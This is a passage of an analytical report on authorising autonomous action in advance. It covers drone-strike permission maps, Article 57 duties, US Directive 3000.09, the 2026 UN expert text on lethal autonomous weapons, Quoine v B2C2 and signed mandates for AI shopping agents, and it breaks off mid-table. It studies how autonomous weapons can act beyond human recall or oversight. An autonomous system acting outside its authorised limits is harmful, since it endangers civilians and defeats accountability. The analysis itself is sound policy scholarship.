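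The map may also need more human attention than Carey expects. A headquarters responsible for 50 kilometres of front to a depth of 25 kilometres would have 1,250 cells to classify if each were one kilometre square. At 30 seconds per cell, this would take one officer more than ten hours, and the first two-hour permissions would expire long before the officer finished. With cells five kilometres square, there would be only 50 to classify, which would take 25 minutes, but many of them would contain both a village and an enemy position.

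Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI if people made the final decision about each cell. But an officer who accepts 1,250 suggestions at a glance is doing what Carey objects to in the approval of strikes. It would probably be better to forbid autonomous attack everywhere by default and require an officer to authorise each exception. The officer could then spend ten minutes on each of a dozen cells, and autonomous attack would remain forbidden in any cell nobody had reviewed.

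Carey's treatment of hospitals is also too permissive. He would still let a machine make targeting decisions alone in a cell that contains a hospital if the machine's certificate were high enough. A certificate can show how reliably the machine tells an ambulance from an armoured vehicle, but not how many patients are in the building at the time or whether the target is worth the risk to them.

Designers also have to decide what a drone should do when its permission runs out. If the most restrictive mode requires human approval and the drone has no link to its operator, it can't attack, but it is still carrying explosives and its battery is running down. Meduza reports that some of the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. A drone that comes down with a live warhead is something like a mine, so the fallback would need to disarm the warhead as well as stop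 the attack.

### When nobody can call off the attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC's online casebook also lists this as customary law, so it should bind states that never joined the protocol. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the target knows what the duty requires. But if a family drives into the cell while the drone in the example is on its way and out of contact, the commander doesn't know and could not stop the drone even if warned.

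Taken literally, Article 57 requires nothing more of the commander at this point, because nothing has become apparent to anyone who could act. Gunners who have fired a shell are in the same position, but only for a minute or so. The drafters can hardly have wanted this reading, since it would let an army escape the duty altogether by buying weapons that never send information back.

A stricter reading is that attackers must do what they feasibly can to stay informed. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, states that the parties cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. A commander who sends a drone that nobody can recall would then need a good reason for not using one that somebody could stop. The ICRC casebook lists the availability of alternatives among the factors that affect which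 precautions are feasible. If a fibre-optic drone and a pilot were available and the cable was long enough, it would be hard to defend sending a drone that could not be recalled. The list also includes the protection of one's own troops and the need to save some weapons for later, so the commander might still have a justification.

Some military lawyers argue instead that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. A drone that could recognise the family and abort would then fulfil the duty by itself. This is attractive because only the drone is in a position to see them. But it would have to judge whether the harm was excessive, which depends on how much the target matters, and the commander's view of that may be hours old. An instruction to abort whenever anyone not recognised as a combatant is near the target would avoid most such judgments. But armies may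 be reluctant to adopt it, because an enemy could then protect a tank by parking it beside a bus stop.

Article 57 also requires attackers to verify targets before they strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that anyone can do this when the software has learned to recognise a type of target but nobody has shown it the particular object it will hit. If selection happens in stages, as Sari argues, people could presumably verify some stages in advance, for example by checking that an area contains enemy armour, but they could not verify the last stage, the choice of a particular vehicle.

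The commander probably does not break the law by failing to stop what nobody could know about, but may already have broken it by launching the attack. The ICRC's position also focuses mainly on the decision to launch, since it requires every possible strike to be lawful in advance, allowing for foreseeable changes. How long the permission lasts therefore matters legally as well as practically. If civilian vehicles enter the cell at random once every ten hours on average, the formula used earlier for minefields gives a 5 per cent chance that one will arrive within half an hour, and a 45 per cent chance within six hours. A commander who chose six hours could hardly claim that the family's arrival was unforeseeable.

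Carey's expiry time helps here because it suspends the attack once the commander's information is too old, even if nobody has noticed a change. But it is a crude substitute for the duty. An expiry time of 4 a.m. doesn't protect a family that arrives at 2:05, and it stops the drone at 4 even if no one has arrived.

### Intent and the author of the boundary

Carey argues that the map also shows who is responsible: "Every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry." After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the officer had classified the cell correctly, whether the drone had been certified honestly, and whether the military need justified opening the cell.

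Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing on Tech Policy Press three months later but not replying directly to Carey, doubts that any scheme built on individual human decisions will be enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law of war treats each attack as the result of a distinct decision, while in a drone swarm the "decision" arises from many sensors and machines interacting. Systems that learn can also reach a goal in ways their designers did not foresee. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim".

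Zaporizhzhia is a poor example for this argument. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators had directed the drone to a specific place. Bomber crews rarely choose individual victims either, and a prosecutor can still ask why they attacked a civilian building. The Bakhmut test would suit the argument better, because the people who launched those drones apparently did not specify an object to attack.

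The objection is strongest when everyone has behaved reasonably, or only a little carelessly. Suppose the officer in the invented example relied on a week-old report that the road through the cell was closed, and the drone killed the family. Carey's record would identify the officer, the report and the time of the decision. But carelessness is not intent, so the record might lead to a reprimand or compensation but probably not to a conviction for a war crime. Naming an author for every boundary is therefore a good way to ensure that someone can be asked to explain, but it only partly answers the complaint that nobody can be punished.

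The record would also have to survive and reach someone outside the army that made it. Mako warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says no one can verify what such drones detected or targeted. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal from an unencrypted computer, but an army that wanted to hide its orders could easily use encryption. Carey's map would improve accountability more if commanders had to lodge a copy before launch with someone who could not alter it.

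The certificates can also go out of date. Mako notes that a software update may greatly expand what a drone can do only a week after an army has written the rules for it. The simplest remedy would be to suspend the certificate after any update that affects targeting or navigation until someone has retested the drone. Because both sides change their software constantly, retesting would be expensive, and commanders would be under pressure to skip it.

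Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that places enforceable duties on states that deploy unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable. Carey's proposal is compatible with this, and his certificates could make such liability easier to enforce. If a manufacturer had certified that its drone drifts by no more than 2 per cent and it drifted by 5 per cent, a court could hold the company liable for exceeding the certified limit without deciding what anyone intended.

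## The United States directive and the United Nations text

Carey's map is only a proposal, but some states already have written rules for weapons that attack without further human approval. The United States has had a policy since 2012. In September 2026, after about ten years of talks at the United Nations, a group of government experts agreed on a text. Neither document seems to require a person to approve each attack, so both depend heavily on what people decide beforehand.

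### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow their users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It separates autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only the targets an operator has selected. The directive therefore can't require an operator to select every target of an autonomous weapon, because that would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

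Suppose an officer releases a weapon against any tank in one map square for one hour, and it destroys six. Senior officials approved the weapon's development and entry into service, and the officer approved the launch, but nobody approved the six strikes individually. The directive allows this, provided the launch was lawful and within the limits of the senior officials' approvals.

The directive relies on testing, limits and training instead of approval for each strike. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the software changes, they must check that its safety features still work. Commanders and operators must understand what the weapon can and can't do.

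The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so an hour over a desert and a month over a province could both comply with this rule if the commander intended that. A weapon that nobody can contact must stop if it can't stay within the limits. This requirement is much like the expiry time in Carey's scheme, and navigation errors can undermine it in the same way.

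One of the directive's five ethical principles for military AI calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requirement is harder to meet without a radio link, because the weapon would have to detect its own misbehaviour. A timer can measure an hour, but software has no obvious way to detect that it has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

### Senior review and its exemptions

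Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they check whether engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended. Both approvals also require a legal review.

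The directive exempts some weapons from senior review and does not cover others. The table shows how it would probably treat machines like those in the earlier cases if they were new American systems.

| Machine | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed underwater survey vehicle | Not covered | None |
| Naval mine | Not covered | None |
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | None |
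| Supervised system that fires by itself at missiles attacking a base or crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt | None |
| Weapon that searches an area for tanks | Autonomous | Twice |
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | Autonomous | Twice |

The exemption for air defence makes sense given the intended targets. It covers only supervised systems that engage equipment rather than people, in response to very sudden or very numerous attacks. But a rule about what a weapon is meant to hit would have done little to protect the aircrew whom Patriot killed in 2003. Exempt systems still have to go through testing and legal review, so the exemption removes only one safeguard.

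A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. This is a good rule, and it addresses the kind of mistake behind Patriot's borrowed automatic mode, but someone has to judge when a change is large enough. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

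Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group, and that experts thought it clarified the process without adding major limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. These assessments are compatible, because officials can follow a clear procedure and still approve a bad weapon.

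Senior reviewers in Washington can find out how often a sensor mistakes tractors for tanks, but however rigorous their review, they can't know when farmers will be harvesting near a village that the weapon will search two years later. The commander has to supply that knowledge, yet the directive doesn't require the commander to write down the limits for a particular launch or the reasons for them. Devitt proposes roughly that kind of record.

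### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force, though an unpublished change is hard to rule out. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, which suggests that it had not yet replaced them. The directive is a policy that the department can rewrite by itself. Senator Kelly has introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for human judgment into law, so that only Congress could remove them.

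The directive may soon have to cover a new organisation. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October that year for beginning initial operations. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

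Vincent's article doesn't mention Directive 3000.09. As written, the directive applies to every combatant command and every other part of the department, so the new command would have to follow it. It is less clear who would design the command's weapons properly, test them and submit them for review, because the directive gives these duties mainly to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. The new command is to have "service-like authorities", which may include buying its own equipment. If so, the directive should give it the same duties, or it could receive weapons that nobody was clearly responsible for testing.

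The command also puts pressure on the reviews because its mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly and keep adapting them. If a manufacturer made a major change to its targeting software every month, and each change needed three months of reviews, three versions would always be waiting for approval while troops used an older one. The department could respond by hiring more reviewers, approving wider ranges of behaviour in advance, or granting waivers. It would probably be most tempted by wider approvals, because the paperwork would still look complete.

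### Britain: a human who can be removed

Britain has avoided setting a minimum level of human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI called for human involvement appropriate to the context, which could mean either supervising a system live or setting its operating limits. Setting those limits amounts to authorising the system's actions in advance.

A British minister has also said that a human must be in the loop, and that it must be possible to remove the human when required. These statements are consistent only if having a human in the loop is the normal arrangement and removing the human is an exception. It then matters who may make the exception, for how long and on what evidence. If a commander can remove the human whenever the radio link fails or targets come too quickly, the exception could cover most of a war like the one in Ukraine. The two British statements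 that Article 36 criticised in 2013 left a similar ambiguity.

At the UN talks, Britain has stressed process more than particular limits. In September 2026, its delegation welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A few days earlier, it had said the text needed to be legally and operationally sound. The delegation did not specify in either statement when Britain would remove the human from the decision.

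### The expert group's text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal meetings, trying to agree on elements of a possible instrument.

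In 2025 the chair asked the group about advance authorisation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target.

The group's drafts leaned towards the second answer. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. The phrase was later changed. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In the new order, "human" may apply only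 to the judgment, so somebody could argue that a computer may supply the control. This is presumably why Greece wanted the clarification. Neither version uses the word "meaningful", and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The drafts placed the most requirements on people before a weapon was activated. The July 2026 version required testing in realistic and varied surroundings, and target selection that was adequately predictable and reliable. It prohibited using a weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC described these provisions and urged states to keep them.

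The drafts seem to have required less of people while the weapon is operating. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, lists a "responsible chain of command" among the July draft's requirements. That keeps someone in charge of a weapon after launch but doesn't mean the person can reach it. For the period after an attack, the July draft required the weapon's operation to be traceable and explainable, and the chair counts measures on responsibility and accountability among the elements that states finally agreed.

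The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but the report is weaker than many states wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. One of the missing paragraphs concerned the manufacture and transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had dropped it a day earlier because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties.

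The United Nations transcript of the meeting records that, just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said one provision on human control did not exclude autonomous functions within limits "previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection. The delegate also said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control. No other delegation asked to speak on the point, but it was late on the last day, and their silence does not show that they agreed. The statement does show that a state could accept the text and still rely on advance authorisation.

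### Where the text draws the line

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He said the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the machine finds the members, the weapon counts as autonomous.

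The American directive draws almost the same line as the United Nations text. It treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. Under either text, "destroy that column on the northern road" and "destroy any tank in this valley" are therefore different kinds of order, even if the same missile carries out both. The distinction is useful because the first order depends on somebody having found the tanks. But that order can still go out of date. If two ambulances join the column while the missile is on its way, a person's earlier choice of the column does not protect them.

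Modern networks make the line harder to apply. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to components functionally integrated into the weapon, while the final text refers only to components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that people can't necessarily determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. This makes the weapon harder to authorise, because a commander may study one drone's camera and the target may then come from a radar that the order didn't mention.

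### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's text creates no new legal duties by itself. It went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters halfway through the conference. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the conference, urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

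On the morning of Saturday 21 November, the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than to negotiate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that the instrument has no clear content or settled legal status. States could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but they would have to agree to do so at a later meeting, where one objection could again stop them.

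Russia had set out its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It said that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It agreed that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose the form. A common rule would then constrain states very little, because a state could call nearly any earlier order a form of control.

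JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. The United States has long held that existing law is sufficient and has preferred non-binding measures. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. On the other side, Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. China was less definite, supporting further development of the rules and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

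The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the decision as a route towards an agreement, while Løvold presented it as a failure. Løvold's reading seems closer to the immediate effect, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon in December 2026 has the same legal duties as before the conference. The future instrument may only restate those duties.

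### The limits the Red Cross wants

The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law. Since 2021 it has recommended limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, operating time, operating area and scale of use. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

Taken literally, the requirement for supervision would exclude the weapons that Wood defends, because nobody can deactivate a weapon that is out of contact. The American directive is more permissive because it lets the weapon end the attack by itself. An automatic stop is good enough for changes that the planners foresaw, such as the end of an hour, but much worse for changes that only a person would recognise as important. The disagreement is therefore about how many important changes the planners can foresee, which surely differs between an empty sea and a village.

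In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also asked states to restore a rule from earlier drafts that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians.

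This rule suits orders given in advance particularly well. If a commander authorises strikes at noon and the weapon acts at four, a tank will usually still be a military object, but the bus may be carrying different passengers. The rule would restrict armies relatively little. A weapon that searches for its own targets could not attack a bridge that matters only because of its location, but people could still select the bridge themselves, since it doesn't move. The limits on time and area would still be necessary, because refugees may be sheltering beside an abandoned tank.

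The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any such weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or has a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because a person who fits the profile may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It adds that police might use the weapons where the law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them.

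### The objection from human dignity

Unlike these reasons, another argument for the ban does not depend on what machines can do or who might acquire them. Its conclusion is the title of *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, and Heyns and Asaro defended versions of the argument years earlier.

The argument starts from the claim that killing is so grave that somebody ought to consider the particular person before deciding to kill them. A machine can't do this, because it only compares a shape or a heat signature with a profile and doesn't understand what a death is. The commander does understand, but the order covered only a category, such as anyone carrying a rifle in a certain wood before dawn, so when the weapon kills someone, nobody has considered that individual. Heyns thought that this reduces people to targets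 and denies their dignity.

If the argument is sound, no prior order can make such a killing acceptable. A longer rehearsal, a smaller area or a shorter permission would narrow the category, but the order would still come before anyone had encountered the person. Better sensors wouldn't help either. The argument also explains why the lost opportunity for mercy matters. A soldier who finds an enemy washing in a stream may be legally entitled to shoot but can decide not to, whereas a machine carrying out an order from the night before can hold its fire only if someone anticipated that situation.

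One reply is that soldiers already kill people by category. The law lets them attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, whoever they are as individuals. Gunners who shell a trench at night don't know who is in it. If dignity requires a decision about each person, it would rule out most artillery as well as autonomous weapons, and few supporters of the ban want that. Those supporters can answer that gunners at least choose a place where they believe the enemy is now, whereas the weapon searches for people and classifies them. This difference is real but seems to be one of degree, and it shrinks when the search area is one trench and the permission lasts ten minutes.

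Wood would reply that machines decide nothing, so it is misleading to say that a machine selects a person for death when the human who set the profile did the selecting. This reply works better against the slogan than against the argument, because supporters of the ban can agree that only the commander made a decision and still object that the decision was about a category.

Others point to consequences. Russia claims autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and if that is true, a ban could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers clearing a district would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill six. It would be hard to tell the families of the four who could have lived that a human decision showed their relatives more respect, especially if the human was frightened or wanted revenge. Supporters of the ban could accept the extra deaths, as people do when they reject torture even where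 it might save lives. They could also dispute the numbers. Russia offered no evidence for its claim in September, and a weapon that can't recognise surrender would have to do very well in other respects to make up for it.

The hardest case for the dignity argument may be a crewed tank. The ICRC's ban would still let an autonomous weapon destroy one. Nobody would have considered the crew as individuals either, and they would die because a sensor matched their vehicle. It is unlikely to matter much to them that the machine classified an object and not a person. If dignity forbids the drone that hunts soldiers, it seems to forbid the weapon that hunts crewed tanks as well.

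The ICRC's practical reasons better explain the distinction between tanks and people. A tank is nearly always a lawful target and a person often isn't, so an order about tanks stays reliable for longer. But if engineers built a machine that recognised surrender and injury more reliably than soldiers do, much of the case for a ban would weaken, and only the dignity argument would be unaffected. Someone who wants the ban to be permanent therefore needs the dignity argument, and has to explain why it doesn't also apply to the people inside a tank.

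## Quoine v B2C2: trades made by software under standing instructions

Commercial law has answered some of the questions that states are still debating in Geneva. Trading firms let software make contracts under instructions they wrote months earlier, and the law usually holds them to those contracts. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered the limits of this approach in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In April 2017, computer programs exchanged two cryptocurrencies, ether and bitcoin, at about 250 times the market rate while no human was watching. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. The judges knew of no earlier case about this kind of mistake in contracts made by algorithms.

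### The fallback price

Quoine ran the exchange and was its main market-maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place these offers. B2C2, an English firm, also made markets on Quoine's exchange. One of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed its trading software almost alone.

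B2C2's software worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen realised that with too few orders the software would have no starting point and would fail, so he gave it a fallback, or "deep price". If orders ran short, it would offer to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, when the usual rate was about 0.04. He had first chosen a much higher figure, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. The fallback protected B2C2 from selling too cheaply when the software couldn't work out a market price. Boonen called it a circuit breaker, although it kept the software trading.

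Four things then went wrong in turn:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing ether–bitcoin orders. It raised no alarm, because the setting that controlled such alerts was off.
2. Over the next six days, other customers' trades used up most of the orders that remained.
3. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated from the few orders left that two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.
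4. The cheaper offers ran out, and B2C2's offers at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin became the best on the exchange.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the usual rate it would have received about 12. Quoine's software did not check whether the customers could pay, and sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned 13.5. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day.

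Quoine's instruction to its software was arguably worse than Boonen's price, which attracted most of the attention in court. Quoine had told the software to buy at the best available price and had set no maximum. A cap of ten times the last normal price would have prevented these trades while still letting the software buy in a volatile market. The loans would have stayed open until someone at Quoine noticed, which would have cost much less than the trades did.

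### Whose knowledge counts

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. Quoine cited a risk statement on its website that reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was therefore that the customers had made a mistake.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court may set the contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew when the contract was made, and nobody at B2C2 knew about these contracts until the next morning.

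The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), was based instead on what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that the programmer's state of mind mattered, but they considered it up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a firm could learn of a fault, leave its software running to exploit it, and plead that the programmer had known nothing when he wrote the program. If Boonen had discovered on 15 April that the Quoter had failed and had done nothing, hoping for a windfall, B2C2 might well have lost.

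The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They found that he hadn't. He had considered a sale at the fallback price unlikely and had given little thought to how one might happen. His choice of price was opportunistic but not sinister. In any case, the majority held, the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

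This reasoning suits software like B2C2's, which the judges called deterministic because it always gives the same output for the same input. Somebody typed in the 10, and a court can ask why. But under this test, it helped Boonen that he had not thought much about when the fallback would operate. A more careful programmer might have listed the possible causes, seen that nearly all of them involved somebody's error, and so been in a weaker position in court. Devitt's commander, by contrast, has to foresee as much as possible before signing. The rule about what a programmer ought to have known reduces the advantage of not thinking ahead, but only where the programmer has also behaved unconscionably.

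### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge sitting in Singapore, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that they were not void, but thought they should be reversible in equity, the more flexible part of the law of mistake. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a major error. Boonen had already settled this by writing in his email that he had designed the fallback for some extraordinary event in the market. No such event had happened, and he would have seen that within a second through B2C2's connections to 15 exchanges.

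Mance objected that the majority's approach would have required Quoine to prove either that Boonen foresaw this particular breakdown or that he believed every sale at his fallback price would be a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, since the same failure could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten a cable.

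The majority replied that the parties had chosen a way of trading in which neither would review a contract before it was made, and that a court would be adding to their bargain if it let them review one afterwards. Certainty matters in such markets because later trades soon depend on earlier ones. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold, on nine other exchanges, nearly a third of the bitcoin it had received. Mance answered that equity can protect an innocent later buyer by refusing to undo a sale.

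On these facts Mance seems to have the better argument. The price was absurd, both sides knew it by morning, and nobody had shown that reversing the trades would harm an outsider. His test would be harder to apply to a price 50 per cent above the market, which could come from a breakdown or a real shortage, and traders might then go to court after every heavy loss. An exchange can avoid many such disputes by agreeing with its customers beforehand that it will cancel, within a stated number of hours, any trade priced more than a stated distance from the last normal price. Quoine had wanted such a power but failed to put it in the contract.

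### Statutes that make automated contracts binding

The Singapore Court of Appeal readily held that two programs could form a contract for their users. In the United States, the rule is in section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York had adopted by 2021. Under this section, programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An "electronic agent" is any program that acts without a person's review, including a simple ordering system from the 1990s. In their official comment, the drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, which is close to the view the Singapore judges later took.

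The Act also gives some relief to an individual who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it. That would not have helped Pulsar, because both sides used programs. For such cases, section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but the ordinary law governs its terms and any defence of mistake.

A newer text goes further. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, published its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it had adopted in July 2024, together with a guide for legislators. It has three main rules:

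- **Validity.** Article 5 prevents anyone from denying that a contract is valid "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". Other grounds, such as fraud, are unaffected.
- **Attribution.** Under Article 7, the parties can agree whose act an automated action is. If they haven't agreed, it belongs "to the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
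- **Unexpected actions.** Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the other party "is not entitled to rely on that action" if two conditions hold. The user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

Quoine's customers seem to meet the first condition for protection under Article 8, because they could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. The second condition is harder to apply because B2C2 knew nothing while the programs were trading, and the article doesn't specify whether it "should have known" what a person looking at the screen would have seen. A judge who agreed with Mance would probably say it should have, while one who agreed with the majority might disagree. The drafters considered a separate rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and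 the circumstances of its use, but left the question to the courts. The parties can also agree to override Article 8, so B2C2 could have relied on the clause that made filled orders irreversible.

A model law has no force until a state enacts it. In *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote, the UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states. Its predecessor, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, has shaped legislation in 88 states, according to UNCITRAL, and the new one has had far less influence so far. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL (2026) described the uptake of its electronic commerce texts in general as "uneven" and outlined a plan to merge six of them, including the 2024 law, into a single text. Some countries may instead adopt the rules through a model statute, described in Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, that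 is meant to help Commonwealth states enact the newer UNCITRAL laws together. For now, ordinary contract law and older statutes will govern most disputes like Quoine's.

All these rules determine whom a contract binds and, in most cases, who pays. They don't establish that the person bound made a good decision, or even thought about it. Commercial law can tolerate this because courts can usually order the money returned, though delay can make that difficult. By the time of the trial, bitcoin had risen so much that the judge refused to make Quoine hand over the coins and left B2C2 to claim damages. Damages could still compensate B2C2, but they could never fully make up for the deaths of the crew of the Tornado that Patriot shot down. The rules also identify whom to sue, which is most of what a trader wants to know, but a bereaved family wants to know much more. A rule that attributes every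 unexpected action to the user is therefore much easier to accept for a trading program than for a weapon.

### Signed mandates for AI agents

Shoppers now give software standing permission to spend money, as traders do. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions, can shop for someone who is asleep or at work. The seller and the bank then need evidence that the customer authorised the purchase.

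Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company published in September 2025 with the support of several large payment firms, is one scheme for providing it. A customer who is present signs the exact basket. A customer who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, and the agent may complete the purchase once the conditions in it are met. The signature is cryptographic, so anyone who later altered the text would invalidate it. Here is how an invented mandate might look:

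| What the mandate records | Invented entry |
|---|---|
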